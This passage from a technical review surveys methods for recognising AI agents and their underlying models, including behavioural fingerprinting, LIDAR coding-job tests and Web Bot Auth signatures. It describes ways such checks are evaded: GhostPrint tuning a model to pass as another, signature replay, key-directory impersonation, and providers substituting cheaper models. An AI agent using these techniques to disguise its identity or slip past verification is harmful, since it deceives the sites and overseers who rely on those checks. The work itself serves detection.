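Text classifiers can also confuse a model with a fine-tuned version of it. In the closed-set test, LLMmap was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with a version that another company had fine-tuned. That version was one of the 42 models used in training. Without it, the classifier could not have learned to tell the two apart.

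A light fine-tune that leaves most of the parent model's habits intact can still be detectable under controlled conditions. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model for one pass over 1,000 examples, and their test detected the difference from the original more than half the time. But they gave both models the same prompts and settings. A marketplace has to recognise agent 8's model whatever instructions its users give it and whatever trade they use it in, so it needs a loose threshold. If a light fine-tune changes the answers less than a new set of instructions does, a threshold loose enough to keep accepting agent 8 will usually accept the fine-tuned descendant too.

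Pasquini and colleagues measured how far five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B had moved from their parent's signature. The closest version had had its refusals removed, so it answers harmful requests that the parent refuses but is otherwise much the same. A marketplace might especially want to catch such a model, but an overall signature is poorly suited to this because it averages one changed habit with many unchanged ones. Checking the answers to each type of question separately should work better. The version furthest from the parent was a medical model whose answers had started to name OpenAI as its developer. Such heavy fine-tuning can make a detector return "unknown" even when a registered operator has done it to its own agent.

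Adding more related models to the database doesn't fully solve the problem. When ten new models were added to its database, LLMmap identified the five with relatives there about as often as the five without (81% and 82%). When it was wrong, its answer was usually another model from the same family. Whether such a mistake matters depends on whether the registry lists products or models.

### When the resemblance is deliberate

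A model may resemble another because it descends from it, or because an operator created the resemblance on purpose. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can use an attack called GhostPrint to tune a weaker model to pass fingerprint checks as a stronger one.

Imitation greatly reduces the value of a positive match. Suppose a test accepts agent 7 in 95% of its sessions and an ordinary outsider in 1%. A match is then 95 times as likely from agent 7 as from the outsider, which is strong evidence for agent 7. If an imitator also passes 95% of the time, a match is equally likely from either and doesn't help distinguish them. The 1% applies only to zero-effort impostors, and the marketplace can't tell from the match whether an outsider is imitating agent 7.

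Imitation weakens a failed match less than a successful one, because an outsider who wants to pass as agent 7 has no reason to fail on purpose. A failed match is still evidence against the claim to be agent 7, though updates, settings or language could also explain it.

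## Recognising unknown agents from their actions

A shopping agent has to click to buy a laptop, even if it writes no messages. In 2026 several research groups showed that such actions identify known agents very well, sometimes perfectly. Few of them tested agents that their classifiers had never seen, and the classifiers usually did much worse on those. An agent's actions depend on both its model and its harness, so an unfamiliar session may mean a new model, a new harness or both.

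### Fourteen models in one harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues gave each of fourteen models two sets of research questions to answer on Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. All the models ran in Midscene, a harness that shows the model screenshots and carries out its clicks. A script logged every click, keypress, scroll and page change with its time. The researchers condensed each session into 41 numbers, such as the average time between events and how widely the clicks were spread, and trained a classifier made of decision trees on these numbers.

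Results are reported as F1, which combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct. Guessing would score about 7%. The headline figure of 96% is for a single model, Seed-2-lite, on one set of research questions. Average F1 across all fourteen models was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks. On one of the shopping sets, F1 for the hardest model to identify was 45%.

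Most of the identifying information was in how long the models paused before acting and how much those pauses varied, rather than in what they did. Skill at the task was unrelated to how easily a model could be identified. Claude Opus 4.6 got 88% of one set of questions right and the small model UI-TARS got 3%, but UI-TARS was much easier to identify.

The classifier needed fairly long sessions to work well. Its average F1 was 27% after ten events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, compared with 75% for complete sessions. Its score also fell as the list of candidates grew, from 97% with two models to 78% with fourteen on one set of research questions. A marketplace would therefore struggle to identify a visitor who leaves after ten clicks and keypresses, especially if its registry is long.

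A site can be designed to collect more identifying information from an agent's short visit. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps that force attacking agents to supply open-ended input such as free text, where models differ most. It favours open-set classification for these traps because defenders can then add new models without retraining.

### Easy to identify, hard to call unknown

When Lugoloobi and colleagues treated each model in turn as unknown, most models had an AUROC above 0.60. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 0.84 on one set of research questions. Seed-2-lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it, but as an unknown model it scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four sets, which is worse than guessing.

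Most of these figures are too low to be of much use in practice. Suppose the scores of known and unknown sessions follow bell curves with the same spread, and the detector is set to falsely reject 5% of known sessions. It would then catch about 41% of the unknown agent's sessions at an AUROC of 0.84, 10% at 0.60 and 2% at 0.38.

Lugoloobi and colleagues explain the reversal by what the two scores measure. The closed-set score measures how distinct an agent is among the agents the classifier was trained on, while the open-set score is lower for an agent whose behaviour resembles theirs. This can't be the whole explanation. A classifier trained on Seed-2-lite hardly ever confuses it with the other thirteen models, so its sessions must differ from theirs. More probably, a classifier trained only on the other thirteen doesn't recognise that difference as a sign of an unfamiliar agent.

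The pause example shows how this can happen. Suppose a third agent's pauses average 9 seconds, with the same spread as those of the fast and slow agents. If the marketplace enrols it, the boundary between it and the slow agent falls at 6 seconds, and the classifier identifies it practically every time. If the marketplace doesn't enrol it, the classifier attributes its sessions to the slow agent with log odds of about 56, compared with about 8 for a typical enrolled session. A detector that uses confidence as a measure of familiarity would rate nearly all the third agent's sessions as more familiar than those of the enrolled agents, and its AUROC would be close to 0.

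Decision trees make a similar mistake. They treat all values beyond a feature's last cut-off alike, so a 9-second pause counts the same as the slow agent's longest pauses. If the detector relied on the classifier's confidence, this may be what happened with Seed-2-lite. A distance test on the same 41 numbers would help to settle it. If that test easily flagged Seed-2-lite, the problem would be the confidence score rather than the 41 numbers.

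Closed-set results are therefore a poor guide to which unknown agents a detector will miss. On the research questions, GPT-5.4 was the easiest model to flag as unknown and the third easiest to identify when known, so the two abilities aren't opposites and seem to be unrelated. Coming from an unfamiliar developer also doesn't seem to be enough to make an agent easy to flag. GPT-5.4 and Seed-2-lite were each the only model from their family in the experiment, but GPT-5.4 had the best result and Seed-2-lite had the worst.

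Yan and colleagues did much better with 25 models behind agents. They chose some of the models at random to be unknown, removed their reference fingerprints and set a threshold based on a target rate for wrongly rejecting sessions from known models. With 20 known models, 5 unknown ones and a target of 5%, the system detected 89.9% of the unknown models and correctly identified 94.7% of the known ones. With 5 known models and 20 unknown ones, it detected at least 95.5% of the unknown models, even at a target of 1%. As in biometrics, a shorter list of known models gives an unknown one fewer entries to match by accident. However, random selection can leave an unknown model's close relatives on the known list, and readers can't tell from an average whether the misses were spread evenly or came from one model like Seed-2-lite.

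### What belongs to the harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran six of their models in a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the text of the page's HTML as well as screenshots. The table shows macro-F1 for classifiers trained on sessions from one harness or from both. Guessing would score about 0.17.

| Training sessions | Research questions, Midscene | Research questions, Browser Use | Shopping, Midscene | Shopping, Browser Use |
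|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A classifier worked well on the harness it was trained on but scored 0.10 on the other, which is worse than guessing. The harness determines what the model can see and which actions it can take, so the same model pauses, scrolls and clicks differently in each. The score was probably so low because the classifier gave most sessions the same few names. A classifier that always gave the same name would score 0.05.

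Such a large change in behaviour might even help a registry of products. In that kind of registry, a listed model in an unlisted harness is an outsider, and the change could push its sessions below the threshold. But this experiment didn't test that, because the classifier had to choose one of the six models, with no "unknown" option.

Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but required collecting sessions for every combination of model and harness. Collecting the main set of sessions took about three days and $2,890 in model fees, while fitting a classifier to one set of tasks took about three seconds.

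Behaviour also depends on the task. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on another averaged 41% or 50%, depending on which set it was trained on, compared with more than 75% when training and testing used the same set. Its score for Qwen3.5-27B fell from 91% and 97% with the same set to less than 2% with different sets. When training and testing were split between Wikipedia and Amazon, the average fell below 30%. A registered agent that starts doing new work can therefore become as hard to recognise as agent 12 was in Portuguese. In general, a change in an agent's behaviour can weaken a detector until someone retrains it on labelled sessions that include the change.

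Some behaviours come from the harness's code. *FP-Agent* reports that Skyvern, an open-source browsing agent, fills in a long text all at once except for the last 20 characters, which it types one by one about 10 milliseconds apart. The researchers found this rule in Skyvern's source code. Another agent produces an extra event whenever it fills in a text field, and they traced this to a line of code that clears the field first.

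Kang and colleagues ran three open-source harnesses, Skyvern, Browser Use and AutoGen, with the same model, and their classifier still distinguished all three. AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button, while Skyvern and the three commercial agents in the experiment did not.

These habits should make it fairly easy to notice a visitor that uses an unlisted harness. But anyone can download Skyvern, and an outsider's Skyvern agent will type its last 20 characters just like a registered agent built on Skyvern. The marketplace would then have to rely on differences between the two agents' models. In that situation, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that most AUROCs were only modestly above about 0.60 and that one model's was below 0.5.

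### Six small coding jobs

A coding agent leaves a richer record than a browsing agent, because the observer can see which files it opens, what it changes and whether it tests the result. Wang and colleagues use this record in a method called LIDAR to check whether a remote service is supplying the model it advertises. A developer who pays for the service runs the harness on his own computer, gives the agent a few small jobs and compares its behaviour with earlier recordings.

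The jobs come in three pairs. Both jobs in a pair ask for the same change to a program, but the second alters one condition.

| Pair | Job | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The agent decides for itself whether to test the fix | The instructions tell it to run the tests and report the result |
| RECOVER | Run the tests, fix a function that checks for even numbers, then confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
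| RESOLVE | Make a function trim user names and convert them to lower case, without changing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires the function to keep capital letters |

Agents can reach the same correct program in different ways. On the first VERIFY job, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests, writing explanations as it worked.

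The six jobs make one fingerprint sample, which LIDAR describes with 272 numbers. Of these, 144 measure behaviour in a particular version of a job, such as whether the agent looked into the temporary error or simply tried again. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations, over all six jobs, of measures such as how often the agent runs commands. LIDAR keeps the results for both versions of a job, not just the difference between them, because the difference is the same for an agent that tests its work in both versions and one that never tests it.

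To score a new sample $x$ against a registered model $c$, LIDAR uses a version of Mahalanobis distance:

$$s(x,c) = \ln \frac{e^{-D_1/8} + e^{-D_2/8} + \dots + e^{-D_n/8}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference samples for the model and $D_i$ is the squared distance from $x$ to the $i$-th sample. Wang and colleagues chose the divisor of 8 in validation tests, and a larger one would make the score drop more slowly with distance. Before measuring the distance, they move each reference sample three quarters of the way towards the model's average, so that one unusual run has little effect. If a model had two reference samples at squared distances of 8 and 80, the score would be −1.7, determined almost entirely by the nearer sample. A model that tests its work only some of the time can therefore be matched from a run with testing or one without.

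The model with the highest score becomes the candidate, and a separate detector decides whether to accept it. The detector's inputs summarise how strong the best match is, how far it is ahead of the other matches and how close the sample is to the reference samples overall. Logistic regression combines these into a number $q(x)$, and LIDAR accepts the candidate if $q(x)$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. Unlike a conformal test, this detector needs training examples of both registered and unknown models.

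If LIDAR accepts the candidate and the candidate is the advertised model, the behaviour supports the service's claim. If LIDAR accepts a different model, the behaviour contradicts the claim. If LIDAR rejects the candidate, the verdict is "unknown".

### Four test unknowns

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent), with separate reference samples for each harness. LIDAR identified the correct model from among all 24 for 91% of samples in OpenCode, 99% in OpenHands and 96% in mini-swe-agent.

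The open-set test had 16 registered models, two from each family. Four others served as development unknowns, for training the detector and setting its threshold, and the last four were test unknowns. In the table, a correct acceptance is a sample from a registered model that the method both accepts and names correctly. The comparison method is LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to eight questions.

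| Harness | Correct acceptances, LIDAR | False acceptances, LIDAR | Correct acceptances, LLMmap | False acceptances, LLMmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 75.8% | 15.0% | 46.3% | 90.0% |
| OpenHands | 70.8% | 11.7% | 52.5% | 100.0% |
| mini-swe-agent | 73.0% | 12.3% | 55.5% | 95.0% |

Wang and colleagues summarise LIDAR's results as a balanced accuracy of about 80%, compared with 50% for rejecting every sample. In OpenHands, LIDAR failed to accept and correctly name 29% of registered samples. Nearly all of these were probably wrongly rejected as unknown, since LIDAR almost never confused one known model with another. Using more of the development data to train the detector and less to set the threshold cut false acceptances to an average of 2.5%, but also cut correct acceptances to 59%. At such rates, how far an operator should trust an "unknown" verdict also depends on how common unregistered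 models are.

The test included only four unknown models, with fifteen samples from each, so the 15% false acceptance rate in OpenCode is 9 samples out of 60. If all nine came from one model, LIDAR would have accepted that model 60% of the time and the other three never. Running the same four models again would reduce the uncertainty about those models, but not about how often LIDAR would accept a different unknown model.

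The test unknowns also all came from model families that LIDAR already covered. The GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families each supplied two registered models, one development unknown and one test unknown. The four GPT models, for example, were 5.6 Sol, 6 Sol, 6 Astra and 6.1 Sol. The test therefore corresponds to the case of the marketplace's first newcomer, whose model belongs to the same family as those of agent 4 and outsider W.

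A model from a new developer could be easier or harder to detect. It would resemble the registered models less than their relatives do, which should help. But LIDAR's detector learned to recognise unknown models from relatives of the registered ones, and in Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on anomalies close to the normal data made detectors worse at finding dissimilar ones. Wang and colleagues could test this with their existing data by leaving out both Kimi models, or both MiniMax models, and treating them as unknown.

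The comparison with LLMmap is not quite fair. LLMmap's detector trained without the four development unknowns, so it had no examples of models it should reject, while LIDAR's had one from each of the test unknowns' families. Some of the gap between 12% and 100% false acceptances could come from this difference. The closed-set results are better evidence that actions are more informative than answers in a coding harness, because they involve no unknowns. In those tests, LLMmap named the right model for about 45% to 56% of samples, LIDAR for more than 90%, and a third method, which compares distributions of answers, for 67% to 81%.

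A marketplace couldn't use LIDAR on an ordinary visitor, because the observer has to choose the jobs, run the harness and know which harness it is. Wang and colleagues did not test unknown harnesses, agents that switch between models, or deliberate imitation. When an operator applies to register a coding agent, the marketplace could run the six jobs to check that the agent uses the model named in the application, but this would not test agents whose operators never apply.

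### Perfect scores on known agents

Three studies of browsing agents report accuracies of 99% or more. The third, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026), uses technical traces instead of behaviour. These include network addresses, encryption settings and what the browser reveals about the computer it runs on.

| | *FP-Agent* | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
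|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Humans | 56 students | 30 participants | The researchers' own visits from two computers |
| Other software | None | 3 conventional crawlers | 3 browser automation tools |
| Evidence | Browser settings; typing, scrolling and mouse use | Request timing, encryption settings and headers; behaviour on the page | Network address, encryption settings and browser settings |
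| Best result | F1 of 1.00 | 100% accuracy | 99.3% accuracy |
| Tested on an unseen agent? | No | No | No |

In these studies, a single kind of evidence was often not enough to identify an agent. *FP-Agent* reached an F1 of about 0.8 with browser settings alone, because three of the agents had identical settings when they ran on the same computer. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, neither encryption settings alone nor headers alone ever identified the Gemini agent correctly, though behaviour alone identified every agent. Fayolle and colleagues got 45% from encryption settings, 60% from network addresses and 93% from browser settings.

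Some of these traces are stable enough for different teams to find them independently. *FP-Agent* and Fayolle and colleagues both recorded 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels for ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers. An agent that runs on its user's own computer usually takes its settings from that computer. The researchers ran such agents on only two or three machines, so their results don't show that a detector would recognise the same agent on a new customer's laptop.

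All three studies tested their classifiers on new sessions from the same agents they had trained on. Kang and colleagues' classifier used behaviour to identify the source of all 210 sessions correctly, with 30 sessions from each of six agents and 30 from humans. By the usual rule of thumb for zero errors, the true error rate on similar sessions is probably below 3/210, or 1.4%. That limit doesn't apply to an agent the classifier wasn't trained on, which it could only mislabel as one of the sources it knew.

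*AgentTrace* (2026), which identifies the model behind an agent from its tool calls and the errors they cause, also assumes that the model is on a known list of candidates. This assumption is reasonable for an investigator who has a complete list of suspects, but not for a marketplace trying to find out whether a visitor is on its list.

High closed-set accuracy shows that the evidence contains differences between agents, which any open-set detector needs. It doesn't show that a new agent will fall outside the range of the known ones, or that the detector will flag it if it does. *FP-Agent*'s classifier might recognise an eighth agent as a machine, because all seven agents jumped straight to the spot they clicked while people moved the mouse there. But *FP-Agent* states that the system was not designed to identify unseen agents. Kang and colleagues did not hold out any version or configuration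 of an agent, and they expect accuracy to decline as agents change. Fayolle and colleagues also caution that future agents may behave differently.

Even known agents were harder to recognise on a new task. When *FP-Agent* trained on two of its three tasks and tested on the third, F1 using behaviour alone fell from nearly 1.00 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser settings, which don't depend on the task, raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the agents ran on the same computers as in training.

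The missing experiment would take little work, because the *FP-Agent* code and all its recorded sessions, about 1,000 for each agent, are public. Anyone could train a detector on six of the seven agents, set its threshold so that it flags 5% of their sessions as unknown, and count how many of the seventh agent's sessions it flags, then repeat this with each agent left out in turn. The three agents with identical browser settings would be the hardest cases. Two of the seven, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source, so anyone could also run them with different models to test whether the detector flags a new model in a harness it was trained on.

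## Agent identification schemes and what a missing credential shows

If agents carried credentials, a marketplace could check a signature instead of comparing how visitors pause and scroll. Researchers and web companies have proposed several credential schemes since 2024. The schemes identify different things, so a missing credential means something different under each.

### What gets the identity

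Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* to indicate which agents are involved in an interaction. Later that year, Chan and colleagues proposed attaching each ID to a single running instance, because two instances of the same product can behave differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain an identifier and attributes such as safety certificates or past incidents. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to that aircraft's maintenance history. If one instance starts many others, links between their IDs could help an investigator trace them back to the original.

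An observer can rely on an agent's ID only if nobody has altered it, its stated author issued it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the author is trustworthy. Encryption and digital signatures can establish that the ID is intact and who issued it. It is harder to prove that the ID belongs to the instance presenting it, and cryptography cannot guarantee that the author is honest.

Authenticated delegation also identifies the person the agent works for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want services to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one service through another or give an app access to their calendar. For example, a user could authorise an agent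 to buy flights from one booking service, which would store the credit card and enforce a spending limit. An unregistered agent could hold a valid credential of this kind, because it comes from the agent's user, not a registry.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the link between an agent and a legal person as a separate layer, called identity binding. This link need not be public. A site might learn only that some real person is responsible for the agent, while a trusted intermediary keeps the person's name for use in legal action.

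*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identities of a model, a configured agent, a running process and a delegated authority. A credential for one of these proves little about the others. A credential for a running process can show that a trusted program is making a request, but it doesn't guarantee what the program will do next. The model card, the usual document for a model, has no cryptographic link to the model that an operator runs.

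### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a simpler scheme for ordinary web requests. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is drafting it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, identify an agent by the web address where it publishes its keys. For agent 7, a signed request to the marketplace would work as follows:

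1. Agent 7's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own website.
2. Before each request, agent 7's software assembles the values to be signed into a short text and uses the private key to compute a signature for that text.
3. The software sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the directory.
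4. The marketplace fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key that the request specifies.
5. The marketplace rebuilds the short text from the request it received. It then uses the public key to check that the signature fits this text, and checks that the signature hasn't expired.

Every signature must cover these values:

| Signed value | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The site's name or the full address of the page | Prevents reuse of the signature on another site |
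| The address of the key directory | Prevents anyone from attributing the request to a different signer |
| Creation and expiry times | Limit how long the signature works |
| A hash of the public key | Selects the right key from the directory |
| A fixed label | Marks the signature as Web Bot Auth |

Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until then, a signature that covers only the site's name works for any request to that site. Someone who obtained agent 7's signed request to view a laptop could reuse the signature to order the laptop. Agent 7 can prevent this by also signing the type of request and the page. The marketplace can refuse a request and list what it wants signed, such as a number that works only once. Even then, the contents of an order, such as the delivery address, remain unsigned unless the agent adds and signs a hash of them.

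The draft provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but sites will accept it until their stored copies expire. The draft's example uses a storage time of one day, so a thief could keep signing as agent 2 for up to a day after the operator removed the key.

Jonathan Hoyland points out in IETF minutes (2025) that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise, an attacker could get the marketplace to store his key from his own directory, then sign a request that names agent 7's directory. If the marketplace searched all its stored keys, it would find a match and attribute the request to agent 7.

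### A registry of signers

The marketplace can't tell from a valid signature who runs the agent or what the agent is for. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a common format for this information. A registry in this format is a plain list, mostly of web addresses. Each address leads either to a key directory or to a card that describes the agent. The card can include a name, contact details, keys, a purpose and an expected rate of requests.

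Anyone can run an agent registry, as a public file or a private service, so an agent missing from one list may be on another. The entries identify signers, and the card describing each signer has no field for the model or harness, so an operator could replace both without changing the entry. Operators write their own cards, and Guerreiro and colleagues say sites must not treat the cards' claims about bots as verified behaviour.

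An entry doesn't have to include a key. One of the draft's examples is a card that contains only a name. An agent listed that way would be registered, but the marketplace would have no key from the registry to check its signature.

### Adoption so far

Work on the standard is behind schedule. The working group was due to submit the specifications for approval in April 2026, according to the IETF notice that formed it. At the November 2025 meeting, several participants were still asking which problem the group was trying to solve. Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS, where both sides present certificates when they connect, as a method that would take fewer resources. The group adopted the protocol draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history page for the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). In late October, that first version was still current, and the group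 had not adopted the registry proposal, which was in its fifth version.

Some companies already check signatures. Akamai, which delivers websites for other businesses, verifies them on its own servers and lets customers decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the verified bots. Cloudflare also recognises signed agents (Xu and Li, *Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026). Checking takes little computing time. The system in Chowdhury's *terms.txt* (2026), which checks signatures along with payment and access terms, added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request.

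Fewer agents appear to sign their requests. Of the thirty products in the index by Staufer and colleagues, only ChatGPT Agent did. Some products are designed to blend in, and the index cites Browser Use's marketing, which promises browsing "like a human." The share of ag

 requests that are signed could be much higher or lower than one in thirty, depending on how heavily people use ChatGPT Agent. The figure is also a year old. Employees of Cloudflare, Google and Amazon wrote the two drafts, so adoption may grow quickly, although this doesn't show that those companies' own agents sign.

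### From "unsigned" to "unregistered"

When an unsigned visitor arrives, the marketplace can conclude that it is an unregistered agent only if all of the following are true:

- The visitor is an agent.
- Every registered agent has a key.
- Every registered agent signs every request.
- Every signature arrives intact, and the marketplace can check it.

An unsigned visitor is often not an agent. Traffic figures from Weiss and colleagues show that a great many visitors are still people, who have no reason to sign anything, and that much of the rest of the traffic comes from crawlers and simple scripts.

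Registered agents may lack keys or choose not to use them. Meunier and Major let each client decide whether to sign, and designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A site can refuse unsigned requests but, as Chowdhury points out, can't force a client to sign. An authorised agent might also use a credential that hides its identity. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for sites to tell wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a specific sender.

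Signatures can also get lost or become impossible to check. Many requests pass through a proxy, a server that forwards them. If the proxy removes the signature headers, the request looks unsigned. If it changes the site's name or another signed value, the marketplace rebuilds a different text from the one the agent signed, and the signature fails. An operator's directory may also be offline, or its own bot protection may block the marketplace from fetching the keys. Meunier and Major recommend treating a request as "unverified" when a site can't get the information it needs, and as "invalid" only when a check fails. A marketplace that counted both as unregistered could turn away every session from agent 7 because of one fault on its operator's website.

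### How much a missing signature is worth

Meunier and Major argue that an unsigned request tells a site nothing about the sender. That is a sensible default, but slightly too strong for a site that knows how often registered agents sign. Suppose the marketplace receives $H$ sessions from people, $R$ from registered agents and $U$ from unregistered agents, with no other scripts or crawlers. Registered agents sign a share $f$ of their sessions, and nobody else signs. The chance that an unsigned session comes from an unregistered agent is then

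$$P(\text{unregistered agent} \mid \text{unsigned}) = \frac{U}{H + (1-f)R + U}$$

With 600 sessions from people, 300 from registered agents and 100 from unregistered ones, the results are:

| Registered agents' sessions that are signed | Chance that an unsigned session comes from an unregistered agent | Chance after removing all the people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 11% | 29% |
| 90% | 14% | 77% |
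| 99% | 14% | 97% |
| 100% | 14% | 100% |

A missing signature is strong evidence of an unregistered agent only if registered agents sign nearly all their sessions and the marketplace can reliably recognise people. Even if every registered agent signed every session, six out of seven unsigned visitors would be people. If the marketplace could recognise people perfectly but registered agents signed only 20% of their sessions, most of the unsigned agents would be registered.

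A missing signature is much more useful for testing a claimed identity. If agent 7's operator has promised to sign every request, an unsigned request that claims to be from agent 7 either came from an impostor or lost its signature on the way. The marketplace can ask for a new signature, which the real agent 7 should be able to supply unless something keeps removing it.

When some registered agents reliably sign their sessions, fingerprinting the rest also becomes easier. If ten of the sixteen registered agents always sign, the marketplace has to compare an unsigned session with only the other six. If each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance that an unregistered agent passes as a registered one falls from 15% to 6%.

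### When the wrong agent signs

An outsider can publish keys on its own website and sign requests correctly with them, so a valid signature doesn't prove that a registered agent sent the request. If the signer's address is not on a marketplace's list of registered agents, that is better evidence of an unregistered agent than a missing signature, but the visitor may still be a registered agent using a new address that its operator hasn't registered yet.

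If a service that runs browsers for many customers signs their requests with its own key, all their agents appear under a single identity, whether or not they are registered separately. Meunier and Major describe a case where both the agent and the remote browser sign. The browser's signature can show that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised it to do so.

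Operators may also share keys between agents, which Meunier and Major advise against. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a service, and only 21.9% treat each agent as a separate identity. These figures don't cover web signing keys, but they suggest that many organisations don't yet keep their agents' identities separate.

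### Finding agents among unsigned visitors

The marketplace still has to find out which of its unsigned visitors are agents. Xu and Li look for evidence, which they call proof of agentness, that a language model is taking part in a session. They want to let agents use a service while keeping out scripts that can submit junk at almost no cost. A signature can't show that a language model is taking part, because a simple script can sign with a valid key.

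One of their methods is a reading test. The site fills a prepared report with randomly chosen names and numbers, then asks a question that the agent must answer from the text. The site can calculate the correct answer from the names and numbers it inserted. In one example, a 624-word laboratory report describes six substances and includes dozens of irrelevant figures, and the agent must identify which of two substances has the higher value on a particular measure.

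Eight language models answered 96.5% of their questions correctly, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two simple text-matching scripts scored 21% and 4%. Each question used an average of 1,647 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. The models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, while the site took about a third of a millisecond to create a question and check the answer.

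A single question isn't enough if visitors can keep trying. The better script would have a 91% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts, if its results were independent. Under the same assumption, if visitors had to answer three questions in a row correctly, the script would have a 0.9% chance of passing on each try, and a model with the average score would have a 90% chance. The questions came from a library of only 40 report templates, so someone who had collected enough of them could write rules for each and do better than both scripts. Xu and Li recommend replacing the library regularly.

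No people took the reading test, though they could presumably pass it with enough time or a chatbot's help. A short time limit might exclude most people who read the report themselves. A script can also use a paid model to pass the test once, then continue without the model. More frequent tests would make this more expensive, but would also raise costs for honest agents.

The other method uses behaviour, as the earlier browsing experiments did, but with a wider range of scripts. Twelve people, six kinds of script and three agents made 720 visits to a test shop to complete three shopping tasks. One script was written to pass as a person, and two used agents' tools to pass as agents. Xu and Li trained four classifiers on page visits for two of the tasks and tested them on the third, using different people for training and testing.

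The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, and the best one labelled all 600 test visits correctly. They sometimes confused scripts with agents, but never confused a person with either. One classifier mislabelled 47 of 360 script visits as agents. All 47 were in the task of shopping for wireless mice, where it got 39% of script visits wrong.

Encryption settings and request headers couldn't separate scripts from agents that used the same tools. Timing was more informative, with a median gap between requests of 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for scripts, but a script can easily add a delay. Counts of actions such as clicks and scrolls improved the classifiers most.

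Each test used a new shopping task, but the agents and scripts were the same as in training. All three agents also ran models from the same family. The results therefore don't show whether the classifiers would recognise an unfamiliar agent as an agent, which the marketplace must do before deciding whether the visitor is registered.

The perfect result for people comes from only 24 visits by four participants. By the rule of three, the true error rate could be as high as 3/24, or 12.5%, even if the visits were independent. At that rate, the marketplace would mistake 75 of the 600 people in the example for software.

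Xu and Li suggest combining the evidence into a score from 0 to 100. A visitor that passes the reading test or presents a verified signature gets 100, and otherwise the score is the classifier's estimated probability that the visitor is an agent. This gives signatures too much weight, because a script with agent 7's key would get 100 without using a model. It would be safer to use the signature to identify the sender and the reading test to check for a model.

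Even a perfect test of this kind would only separate agents from other visitors. If registered agents signed 20% of their sessions in the marketplace example, the test would find 340 unsigned agent sessions, 240 of them from registered agents. The marketplace would still need open-set identification to pick out the 100 from unregistered agents.

### Checking the model behind a signature

A signed agent may not run the model its operator claims. Agent 5's operator could register the agent with an expensive model and later switch to a cheap one, and the agent's signatures would remain valid. The marketplace can use verification to check for a switch, since the operator has named a particular model. The equality tests and the six coding jobs described earlier suit this task if the operator cooperates.

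Signatures make the statistical work easier because they link an agent's sessions. The marketplace can pool these sessions to detect smaller differences, but it must first check that they come from one agent. A shared key would mix several agents' behaviour in the same reference samples.

Signed sessions are less useful for checking the original claim. If agent 5 ran the cheap model from its first day, the marketplace's reference samples would all come from that model, and every later session would match them. To detect the substitution, the marketplace would need samples of the advertised model from an independent source, such as the model's developer, preferably recorded in agent 5's harness on similar tasks.

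## What an unknown verdict is worth and how to act on it

Suppose an unsigned agent session reaches the marketplace and the detector returns "unknown". The chance that the session comes from an unregistered agent depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of tested sessions that come from unregistered agents. The base rate can matter more than the quality of the detector.

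### From error rates to a probability

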